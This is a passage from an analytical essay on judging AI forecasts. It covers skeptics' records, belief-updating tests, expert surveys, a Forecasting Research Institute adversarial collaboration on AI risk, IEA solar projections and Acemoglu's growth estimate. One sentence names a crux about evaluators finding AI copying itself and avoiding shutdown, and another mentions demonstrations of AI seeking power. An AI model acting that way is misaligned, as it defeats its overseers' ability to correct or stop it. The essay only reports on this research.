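A ledger can also grade a forecast about capability as if it were about impact. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The ledger marks this as missed because the number of US radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. Those figures show that his advice was bad, but they don't show whether software could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021, so his forecast about capability could still have been right.

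The ledger's one success credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with predicting that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, because he had bet on it against the researcher Paul Christiano. But the bet shows only that Yudkowsky considered this more likely than Christiano did, so he could have made it while thinking gold was improbable.

Todd and the ledger seem to disagree about company leaders partly because their standards differ. Todd suggests that if a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18. By that standard, a forecast that comes true a year late is a near miss. In the ledger, it counts as a failure. Both standards are reasonable, though Todd's becomes very forgiving with longer forecasts. Musk's 2024 prediction was for about 20 months ahead, so tripling that would give him until 2029. A delay that long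 would matter to someone deciding whether to retrain workers by 2027.

### Whether test scores say anything about useful work

Skeptics can reasonably object to much of this evidence because AI companies train their systems to do well on tests, and test tasks are neater than real work. A forecaster who underestimated AI scores on the MATH benchmark may therefore not have misjudged anything that matters to the economy.

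Epoch AI takes seriously the objection that tests may not reflect real work. RE-Bench is meant to show how well AI can do AI research, but its tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, unlike a real project with millions of lines of code. Some people with long timelines accept that test scores will rise quickly. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades, is that Erdil considers tests a worse guide to progress toward AGI than Lifland does. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has similarly said that models become more impressive at the pace that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the pace that people with long timelines predict.

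As with the bar exam, a wrong forecast about the test itself still counts as wrong despite the objection. But the objection does limit what an assessor can conclude about someone who never made such forecasts. AI saturating a test doesn't count against an impact skeptic like Erdil, provided he said beforehand that it wouldn't.

Revenue is a better check on whether the tests matter, because customers don't pay for test scores. If high scores had little to do with usefulness, sales should have lagged behind them. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted most of the test scores accurately but underestimated revenue by almost half.

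Epoch AI considered whether anything besides underestimating growth could explain the low forecasts. Some respondents could have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which would have been lower. But of 33 people who explained their forecasts, nine clearly had annualized revenue in mind and only two clearly meant the full year. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was also out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Actual revenue reached $30.4 billion, a 4.8-fold increase in a year.

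The share of work that AI assists with, a measure impact skeptics should prefer, also exceeded forecasts, though by less. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters expected the share to be 4% by the end of 2025, and that it was 5.7%. This makes it hard to argue that AI only got better at tests.

Neither figure shows a transformation. Firms may pay for AI tools before they know whether the tools help, and may cancel later. Revenue also depends on prices, and a company can raise sales for a while by charging less than its services cost to run. $30.4 billion is about 0.1% of US GDP, so it could double several times without a visible effect on growth.

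An assessor should also give the revenue result less weight than its size suggests, because it surprised both sides. If skeptics would have given revenue of $30 billion or more a 5% chance and enthusiasts a 15% chance, the result favors the enthusiasts by 3 to 1. That is about as much as the four AI outcomes in the XPT favored the experts, if those outcomes shared a single cause. Revenue of $30.4 billion is evidence against the view of a skeptic who forecast $10 billion, but it doesn't prove that an enthusiast who forecast $16 billion was right.

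## Telling a firm skeptic from one who does not update

A skeptic can build a good record on resolved questions without having thought about any of them. Someone who says "not this year" every year about a rare event is right until the year it happens, and until then gives the same answers as a careful skeptic.

### The forecaster who always says no

Correctly predicting each year that AI transformation won't begin is weaker evidence for a skeptic's view than it seems. Suppose one person thinks transformation has a 2% chance of beginning in any year if it hasn't begun already (a 2% hazard rate), and another thinks the chance is 10%. The chance of ten years without a transformation is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, on the first view and 0.90¹⁰, or 35%, on the second. Such a decade therefore favors the 2% view by only 2.3 to 1. A transformation in any one year would favor the 10% view by 5 to 1, about as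 strongly as 19 years without one would favor the 2% view.

The table compares other yearly probabilities with the 2% view.

| Yearly probability | Chance of ten quiet years | After ten quiet years | After one arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.2 to 1 for 0% | 0% is ruled out |
| 10% | 35% | 2.3 to 1 for 2% | 5 to 1 for 10% |
| 29% | 3% | 26 to 1 for 2% | 15 to 1 for 29% |

The last row describes an enthusiast who says every year that there is an even chance of transformation within the next two years. If ten years pass without it, he can't say he was merely early, because the record counts heavily against him. The record counts even more heavily against someone who says each year that he is 90% sure transformation will come within a year. After three wrong forecasts in a row, it favors the 2% view by about 940 to 1.

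Many enthusiasts expect the yearly probability of transformation to rise as AI improves. If an enthusiast's probability rose steadily from 1% to 10% over a decade, ten years without transformation would favor a constant 2% forecast over the enthusiast's by only 1.4 to 1. An assessor therefore has to know what probability an enthusiast gave to each year before counting the years without transformation against them.

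Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) illustrates the general problem with a fictional futurist who answers every claim about a new technology by saying it won't change anything. He gets the best Brier score of anyone, but a rock with "NOTHING EVER CHANGES OR IS INTERESTING" carved on it could replace him.

In another of Alexander's stories, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Honest vulcanologists read the signs and sometimes raise false alarms. Members of a cult secretly consult a rock with the words "there is no eruption" written on it. The island's queens punish false alarms and promote those who were confident and right, so after 500 years all the advisers belong to the cult. They unanimously tell the last queen not to worry, and the eruption kills everyone.

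The cult's record was not good evidence. A volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year has about a 61% chance of staying quiet for 500 years, so the record favors "never" over "1 in 1,000" by only 1.6 to 1. Alexander also worries that someone who starts out 99.9% sure will consult several experts, hear them all agree and become 99.999% sure, when the experts were only using the rule she started with. These experts are Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, so their agreement should leave her at 99.9%.

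The blogger Zvi replied in *Rock is Strong* that such a rule works in some places if all you want is an answer that is almost always right. That's true, and it is a fair defense of skeptics whose readers only want to know whether to ignore this week's announcement. It doesn't help a government that has to decide whether to prepare for the rare case where the rule fails.

Alexander's stories suggest how to tell a firm skeptic from one who does not update before the event. The honest vulcanologists become less sure when the lava looks odd, even if they still think an eruption is unlikely. An assessor can ask a skeptic for her probabilities on several technologies at several dates. If she gives 1% for AI, fusion and flying cars, and gave the same 1% in 2019 and 2026, she has probably stopped looking at the evidence.

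### Why a good forecaster's revisions are hard to predict

A forecaster who has used all her evidence can't know which way she will revise next. If she is at 5% today and expects to be at 10% next year, she already has a reason to go higher and should do it now. For any fixed event, then:

expected next probability = current probability

A skeptic's estimate can fall more often than it rises if the rises are larger. Take the skeptic from the earlier example, who gives transformation a 5% chance. She thinks AI has an 80% chance of completing month-long software projects by the end of 2028 if transformation is near, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Overall, she should expect AI to complete them with probability 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23%. If it does, her estimate for transformation should rise to 17.4%, and if it doesn't, it should fall to 1.3%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities,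 is 0.23 × 17.4% + 0.77 × 1.3%, or 5%, the same as her starting estimate.

So she has a 77% chance of lowering her estimate slightly and a 23% chance of raising it a lot. Skeptics who lower their estimates slightly in most years may be updating well. The years when something surprising happened are much better evidence of whether they update.

The rule works only if the event stays the same. "By the end of 2036" is fixed, but "within ten years" refers to a later period each time someone says it, so a forecaster can rationally expect their probability for it to rise.

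A skeptic can also update without changing her median date. Someone who gives transformation a constant 2% chance each year has a median date about 34 years away, and that date moves a year later with every year that passes without transformation. If she kept the same date for six years, she would in effect have raised her estimate of the yearly chance.

### A test of belief revision

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test that doesn't require anyone to know what the evidence was worth. They measure how much someone's belief moved by squaring each change in her probability and adding up the squares. They measure her uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If she updates correctly, her average movement equals the average fall in her uncertainty.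 When a question has received a final answer, no uncertainty is left, so

expected total movement = p(1 − p)

where *p* is her first estimate.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. An observer initially puts the chance of two heads at 25%.

| Tosses | Estimates | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
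| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four outcomes are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which is 0.25 × 0.75. The observer updated perfectly every time, yet her movement was always 2/16 above or below the average.

That is why nobody can use the test to show that one person is being stubborn on one question. The forecaster with the 2% hazard rate gives transformation an 18% chance within ten years, so her expected movement is 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.15. If nothing happens, her estimate falls from 18% to zero in ten small steps, and her total movement is only 0.003. She is updating correctly, even though so little movement looks like extreme rigidity, and this will happen 82% of the time. In the other 18% of cases, her estimate jumps to 100%, and her movement averages 0.80.

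Too much updating is easier to detect than too little. According to Augenblick and Rabin, someone who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.69, where movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability. A person whose forecast about AI rose from 50% to 90% and then crossed between 90% and 10% four times would exceed that limit and would be reacting to headlines.

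For ordinary cases, the recommended minimum for using the test is a total movement of 3 in the data. This is hard for skeptics to reach because their estimates are usually low. A forecaster who starts at 5% can expect a movement of about 0.05 per question, so she would need more than 60 questions followed to the end. No AI skeptic has published a record like that. An assessor could still apply the test to a panel such as LEAP once enough of its questions have answers, provided the organizers ask the same people about the same events several times.

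Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do the same on others, so the habit seems to be a personal trait.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This may explain why Tetlock's hedgehogs changed their minds far too little when events surprised them. Most AI news is weak evidence about the economy of 2036. If the finding applies to AI forecasts, skeptics and enthusiasts will both overreact to a disappointing product launch or an impressive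 demonstration, and underreact to the rare result that should change their minds.

### No revision, one-way revision and a changed definition

A probability that never changes may be correct. The impact skeptic who gives transformation a 5.6% chance even if AI can do most office work has no reason to react when AI learns to do that work. The assessor should compare how much each skeptic updated with how much her own earlier numbers implied she would. If the skeptic at 5% stays there after AI completes the software projects, she needs to explain which of her earlier numbers was wrong.

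A forecaster can revise in the same direction every time and still be updating correctly, even though the pattern can look suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win if he avoids a gaffe for three weeks, and an observer whose estimate of his chances rises from 12.5% to 25%, 50% and finally 100% as each week passes without one. Each increase was correct because a single gaffe would have sent the estimate to zero.

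The rule about expected revisions limits how often such runs can happen. If a skeptic starts at 2%, the chance that her estimate for the same event will ever reach 8% is at most 2/8, or one in four, because a higher chance would put her average future estimate above 2%. One skeptic who climbs from 2% to 4%, 6% and 8% may just have seen surprising evidence. If half the skeptics who began at 2% climb to 8%, they were as a group too confident at the start or overreacted later. An enthusiast who starts at 80% likewise has at most a one in four chance of ever falling to 20%.

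Neither of these checks will catch a change in what the forecast means. A skeptic can keep saying 5% for ten years while using "transformation" to mean something larger each time AI improves. Each new definition describes a less likely event, so by staying at 5% she has raised her estimate for the old one without admitting it. A believer can do the reverse, keeping an early date by counting smaller changes as transformation without saying so.

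### How forecasts of AI have moved

LEAP has the best published data on how people revise their forecasts, because it surveyed the same people again. Its panelists assigned probabilities across Silver's scale of technological impact in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
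|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts and superforecasters both raised their estimates, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs by about twice as much. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely have an effect like electricity's grew from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from a "technology of the decade" to a "technology of the century".

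The institute also reported that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than that. The 74% is a poor measure of stubbornness, because a point on this scale is the distance between electricity and the Industrial Revolution. Someone whose expected level went from 7.5 to 8.4 would count among the 74%. Of those who moved more than a point, about 40 went up and 29 went down. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur more than one time in five.

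These figures show that many of the forecasters changed their minds, but not whether they changed them by the right amount. Augenblick and Rabin extended their test to quantities, where the average squared change in a forecaster's expected value should equal the average fall in the variance of her forecast. LEAP's panelists gave a whole distribution each time, so the institute could use its existing data to check whether the people whose forecasts changed most also became more certain.

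#### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the questions have hardly changed, so different wording can't explain much of the movement in the answers. AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, and the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported the results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

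| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

(The 2022 date depends on rounding. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the forecast as 37 years, which leads to 2059, while Grace and colleagues call 2047 a shift of 13 years, which implies 2060.)

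The group's forecast date for machines that can do every task barely moved between 2016 and 2022. Keeping nearly the same date was still a revision, because six years without such machines should have pushed it later if the group had learned nothing else. The date then moved about 13 years earlier in a little over a year, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

But each survey had different respondents, so some of the movement may not reflect anyone changing their mind. If 60 of 100 respondents say 2070 and 40 say 2040, the median is 2070. If the next survey reaches 40 people who say 2070 and 60 who say 2040, the median falls to 2040 even though nobody has changed their forecast. The risk was greatest between 2022 and 2023, when Grace and colleagues widened the sample from two publication venues to six and the number of participants nearly quadrupled.

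The five-year shift between the 2023 and 2024 surveys is smaller but easier to trust, because both surveys drew on six venues. But only 10% of the people invited to the 2024 survey replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies publish less at these venues than they used to. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

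All three changes in the series were toward earlier dates, but three are too few to show that the group updates too slowly, since three coin tosses come out the same way a quarter of the time. Repeated changes in one direction can suggest slow updating because researchers who expect the next survey to give an earlier date should already have moved their own. The direction of change also depends on which survey comes first. The respondents Müller and Bostrom surveyed in 2012 and 2013 gave a median of 2040 for an easier milestone, machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. A series starting there would move two decades later by 2016 and then back again, although much of that movement probably comes from the different question and respondents.

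#### Metaculus and named forecasters

Metaculus collects forecasts continuously, so its median date for advanced AI can move in any week. The median has moved later in some periods and earlier in others, which counts against the claim that forecasts only get shorter. The same record shows that a skeptic is wrong to say that enthusiasts always push their dates back. One would expect a crowd that reacts to evidence to move its forecast in both directions, although the crowd on Metaculus also changes as people join and leave.

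Tracking named people avoids that problem. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects the median dates that well-known researchers and forecasters gave at up to four points between 2023 and April 2026. Some expect full automation of cognitive labor within a few years, while others, such as Ege Erdil, expect it to take much longer. But the list began with people who had published at least two precise forecasts, so it leaves out doubters who never gave a number, the people whose rigidity is most in question.

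### Telling a refinement from moved goalposts

People sometimes have good reasons to change a claim. A test may turn out to be flawed, or a forecaster may realize that her question didn't capture what she meant. An assessor shouldn't treat every change as cheating, but can ask four questions about each one.

1. Did the forecaster record the old result before changing the claim?
2. Would she have made the same change if the result had gone her way? If a test is too flawed to count when AI passes, it was also too flawed to count when AI failed.
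3. Did she raise or lower her probability for the new claim? Passing the bar exam, for example, is at least some evidence that AI will be able to practice law. If she gave legal practice 5% before the exam and 5% afterward, she has to say that the exam was no evidence at all, and ideally she said so in advance.
4. Does the new claim have its own threshold, date and judge?

The third question is the most useful, because moving the goalposts is mainly a way to avoid updating. A skeptic who adopts a harder test has updated honestly if she also admits that AI is closer to passing it than she expected, but probably has not if she is exactly as doubtful as she was about the easier one.

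The Forecasting Research Institute openly corrected its report on LEAP's three scenarios. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a reader who had complained said publicly that they could see what had changed. But even careful organizations can define a term inconsistently. The main text of the institute's summary of LEAP's 2026 forecasts defines AGI as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote defines it as one that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. Someone comparing this forecast with the next could think the forecasters had changed their minds when only the definition had changed.

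Enthusiasts more often change the date of a forecast than the definition. Musk, for example, followed his missed forecast for 2025 with one for 2027. Making a new forecast is legitimate, but if he had thought the first date probable, missing it should have made him less confident about the second. No one can check whether it did unless he gives probabilities.

### Cruxes and bets

Both sides can avoid these arguments more easily if they decide in advance what would change their minds. A question whose answer would do that is called a crux. A good crux must be uncertain, and its possible answers must lead to different beliefs.

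Whether AI completes the software projects is a fairly good question for the skeptic at 5%. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, her uncertainty about transformation is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Learning the answer would reduce it by 0.0046 on average, or about 10%. If she would stay at 5% whatever the answer, learning it would not reduce her uncertainty at all.

Comparing cruxes can also show why an argument is making no progress. Suppose AI succeeding at the projects would raise an enthusiast's estimate from 50% to 80% but leave an impact skeptic's at 5%. They should stop arguing about software and look for a question whose answer would change both estimates, such as whether firms that use AI heavily grow faster than their competitors.

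A bet is a stronger test because someone loses money. If a skeptic gives an event a 5% chance and an enthusiast gives it 40%, both should like a bet in which the skeptic pays $400 if it happens and receives $100 if it doesn't. The skeptic expects to gain $75 on average and the enthusiast $100. To make the bet, they have to agree on the wording, the deadline and a judge, and that agreement is often more valuable than the money.

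Bets on transformation are hard to arrange because an enthusiast may think that money will matter much less after a transformation or that nobody will be around to collect. The usual solution is for the skeptic to pay first. She might give the enthusiast $1,000 now, and he would repay $1,300 plus interest in 2037 if no transformation had happened. If she thinks the chance of transformation by then is 5% and he thinks it is 40%, both expect to come out ahead. She does have to trust that he will still have the money to repay her.

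A bet is a less precise measure of someone's belief than a stated probability. This one would show only that the skeptic's figure is below about 23% and the enthusiast's is above it. Refusing a bet shows even less. It is weak evidence that someone is less sure than they sound, because people also turn down bets when they dislike gambling, disagree about the terms or don't want to give a critic publicity. Any of these could explain why Musk hasn't answered Marcus's million-dollar offers.

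### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and try to agree beforehand on what each result would mean. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) reports two such studies of 6,181 people in the United States, which tested rival hypotheses about politics and closed-mindedness. The collaborators defined rigidity as updating less in response to evidence, so an extreme opinion did not in itself count as rigid. The same definition would suit views on AI, since someone who puts the chance of near-term transformation at 1% may be more open to evidence than someone who puts it at 50%.

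Participants in adversarial collaborations don't usually convert each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of researchers who had taken part in one said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of them said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

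*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were skeptical. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes that would have answers by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

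| | Skeptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups barely moved closer together, and many participants whose estimates did change said the arguments weren't the reason. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so a lack of understanding doesn't seem to explain why they moved so little.

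Both groups expected AI to exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by the end of the century. But their median dates for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. They were closer to impact skeptics than to capability skeptics, though the impact they doubted was a catastrophe, not economic growth, so their forecasts are weak evidence about the chance of an economic transformation.

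The search for cruxes was even more discouraging. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of participants, or roughly 5%. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its capability, though often debated, were not strong cruxes for either side. The groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned participants cared about research on making AI's goals safe, while the skeptics cared about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

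One commenter on the institute's post said that an argument must be weak if it can't persuade people chosen for their forecasting record, and that the result would have looked different if the skeptics had raised their estimates to even 1% or 2%. This has some merit, since long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong. But the superforecasters in the XPT also badly underestimated AI's progress. So the skeptics' lack of movement is some evidence about the argument and some about them, and with 22 participants it's hard to say how much of each.

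If no available evidence was worth much to the skeptics, then going from 0.10% to 0.12% was about right and doesn't show that they were refusing to update. They had also said in advance what would move them further, which a habitual doubter never does. Most of the questions are due to be answered by 2030, and anyone will then be able to compare each participant's new estimate with the one he or she promised. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published later in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes the project.

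The institute suggested that the deeper disagreement was about how the world works. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on AI risk debates from Lex Fridman's podcast, similarly traces the disagreement to different beliefs about what causes what. Such beliefs change slowly because few single events bear on them.

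One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Deferring to peers is reasonable if they have better evidence. But if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group can keep its view long after the evidence has changed, and then shift all at once.

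## Judging institutions' forecasts of economic effects

Skeptics often cite official growth forecasts, most of which show the US economy growing by about 2% a year. But an economist at a budget office could give AI a 10% chance of transforming the economy, and her office would still publish 2%, so these forecasts don't show how likely the economists behind them think transformation is.

A forecasting office publishes a central path, usually the one it considers most likely, and a 10% chance of a large economic change doesn't alter which path is most likely. Its staff also fit their models to past growth data, which include no AI transformation. The office has an incentive to keep revisions small, because it would have to defend a move from 2% to 4% to everyone whose budget depends on the forecast, while hardly anyone objects to a move from 2.0% to 2.1%.

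Suppose the economist sees a 90% chance that growth over the next decade will be ordinary, which to her means about 2% a year with a standard deviation of one point, and a 10% chance that it will average 10% a year. Her most likely figure is 2%, her median is 2.1% and her mean is 2.8%. Even the mean looks like a mild disagreement about ordinary growth. A range covering the middle two thirds of outcomes would run from about 1.1% to 3.4% and leave out the boom. Yet ten years of 10% growth would make the economy 159% larger, compared with 22% larger at 2% growth.

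A published growth forecast of 2% is equally compatible with a 0.1% chance of a boom, so enthusiasts can't claim that the office privately agrees with them either. To learn what its economists believe, an assessor needs a range that includes unlikely outcomes, scenarios with probabilities attached, or a stated probability of growth above some threshold.

### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

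Institutions can also remain skeptical long after the data contradict them. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual World Energy Outlook. For years, its main scenario showed yearly additions of solar power leveling off or falling, while actual additions grew rapidly. The world added less than 20 gigawatts (GW) in 2010, 40 GW in 2014 and 97 GW in 2017, according to an IEA commentary, *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* In 2024 it added 593 GW, according to a pv magazine article by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland.

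The table compares some of the projections with what happened. The first two come from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics to again highlight IEA's unrealistic renewable scenarios*, the third from ScienceAlert and the last from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

| Projection | What it showed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 outlook | 180 GW installed in total by 2024 | The total passed 180 GW by January 2015 |
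| 2015 outlook | Yearly additions below the 2013 level, about 40 GW, until at least 2035 | 97 GW in 2017, 593 GW in 2024 |
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW a year, then a decline | 97 GW in 2017, 593 GW in 2024 |
| 2018 outlook | Yearly additions falling to 90 GW by 2035 | 593 GW in 2024 |

Additions in 2024 were about 15 times the ceiling in the 2015 outlook and 6.6 times the 2018 outlook's figure for 2035. All four errors were in the same direction. According to Green Car Reports, the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra charted the projections back to 2002 and found that each edition raised the starting point to match the latest data but never changed the trend after it. By 2015 anyone could have predicted that the next revision would be upward, which shouldn't be possible if a forecaster has used all the evidence.

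#### The agency's reply

The agency replies that its scenarios aren't forecasts. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025), its summary of the 2025 outlook, says this of the outlook's scenarios. In 2015 the agency's director, Fatih Birol, said that the solar numbers reflected government support at the time and would rise if support rose. He added that those in its climate-policy scenario, which assumed strong support, were "on the dot".

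He was right that a projection with fixed policies is a conditional forecast, and that nobody can fairly score it if governments later change their policies. But policy changes explain only part of the error. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections in the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey noted that the cost of solar panels has fallen by 20% to 25% with every doubling of cumulative production. Suppose the world had already built 500 GW and then added a steady 100 GW a year for two decades. The total would double 2.3 times, and costs would fall by 40% to 49%. With the same policies and much lower prices, buyers would probably install more than 100 GW a year. Koomey also asked why keeping a policy would stop exponential growth if the policy had caused it.

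The scenario with strong policies was also too low. Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion* reports that the 2016 version projected annual additions averaging 74 GW and passing 90 GW by 2030. Actual additions passed 90 GW in 2017. The agency does call its medium-term reports forecasts, and it had to revise those upward for years too, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA: Renewable electricity set to grow 40% globally by 2022*.

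Some critics have interests of their own. The LUT researchers, for example, publish a rival scenario with about four times as much solar power in 2050 as the agency's most ambitious one. Hoekstra didn't think the established energy industry had manipulated the projections. Commercial forecasters also struggled. In 2019 BloombergNEF expected the world to install 124 to 157 GW of solar in 2021, but it later raised that forecast to 160 to 209 GW, as PV Tech reported. This makes a shared habit of mind a more plausible explanation than bad faith.

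Institutions may still be underestimating solar power. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared its own cost forecasts with scenarios in a database maintained for the UN's climate panel. Solar costs were above the median forecast in 85% of the scenarios, compared with about half if the two had agreed. According to TaiyangNews, the IEA's 2025 outlook has solar additions averaging 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, which is again close to the current level. That could be right this time. The agency's revisions also no longer all go in the same direction. In October 2025 it lowered its forecast for 2025 to 2030, citing slowdowns in China and the United States, as reported in pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

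Extending the trend would have produced errors too. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, up from about 0.2%, after three decades of growth at 42.5% a year. The paper cautioned that production was likely to depart from exponential growth. That caution was justified, because yearly additions grew by about 30% a year between 2017 and 2024, much too slowly to reach 20% by 2027.

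The solar record is a reason to be wary of official forecasts of AI adoption, but a weaker reason to be wary of official forecasts of GDP. The LUT researchers found that the agency was largely accurate about total energy demand while being badly wrong about solar. By Birol's figure, solar was only 0.1% of the global energy mix in 2015, so a huge error about it hardly affected the total. An institution could similarly underestimate the growth of AI tenfold and still be right about GDP for years.

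### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known skeptical estimate of AI's effect on growth comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated *The simple macroeconomics of AI* in 2024 and published it in the journal Economic Policy in 2025. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of labor and capital combined, over ten years. He used Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain for the whole economy is roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving on them.

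1. Tasks exposed to AI account for about 20% of the economy. The figure comes from a study that rated which tasks language models could speed up.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those tasks within ten years. This comes from a study of computer vision. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI saves about 27% of labor costs on the tasks it affects, judging from early experiments with writers and customer-service staff. Labor is a little over half of all costs, so the total saving is about 15%.

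Acemoglu's initial estimate is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15, or about 0.7% over ten years, which adds only 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. He then lowered the ten-year figure to a little over 0.5% because the experiments had tested easy-to-learn tasks and he expected AI to do worse on hard ones.

Each input could now be higher. The task ratings date from the time of GPT-4, and a figure for cameras that inspect bread or car parts was always a weak guide to software that writes text. AI systems can also complete much longer tasks than they could in 2024. The table shows how the result changes with higher inputs.

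| Assumptions | Exposed | Profitable | Saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Twice as many tasks profitable | 20% | 46% | 15% | 1.4% |
| All three inputs doubled | 40% | 46% | 30% | 5.5% |

Others have updated the inputs to Acemoglu's framework. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) used newer studies and projects a gain of 1.5% by 2035, about twice his, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Karger and colleagues also report estimates by Aghion and Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's. The framework's results therefore vary widely, depending largely on the inputs chosen.

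But doubling every input still adds only about half a percentage point to annual growth, so better inputs alone won't make the estimate a forecast of transformation. The more serious objection is that the estimate counts only savings on tasks people already do. It omits new products and faster research that brings later inventions sooner, which could be AI's largest effects. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes, and becomes unreliable if AI makes many tasks almost free.

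Acemoglu could fairly reply that he has no data on those channels and shouldn't assume large gains without any. But his 0.7% is then a narrower estimate of how much cheaper existing work would become if AI stayed roughly as useful as the early experiments suggested. It doesn't account for the chance that AI will do much more, and readers shouldn't take that to mean the chance is zero.

### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

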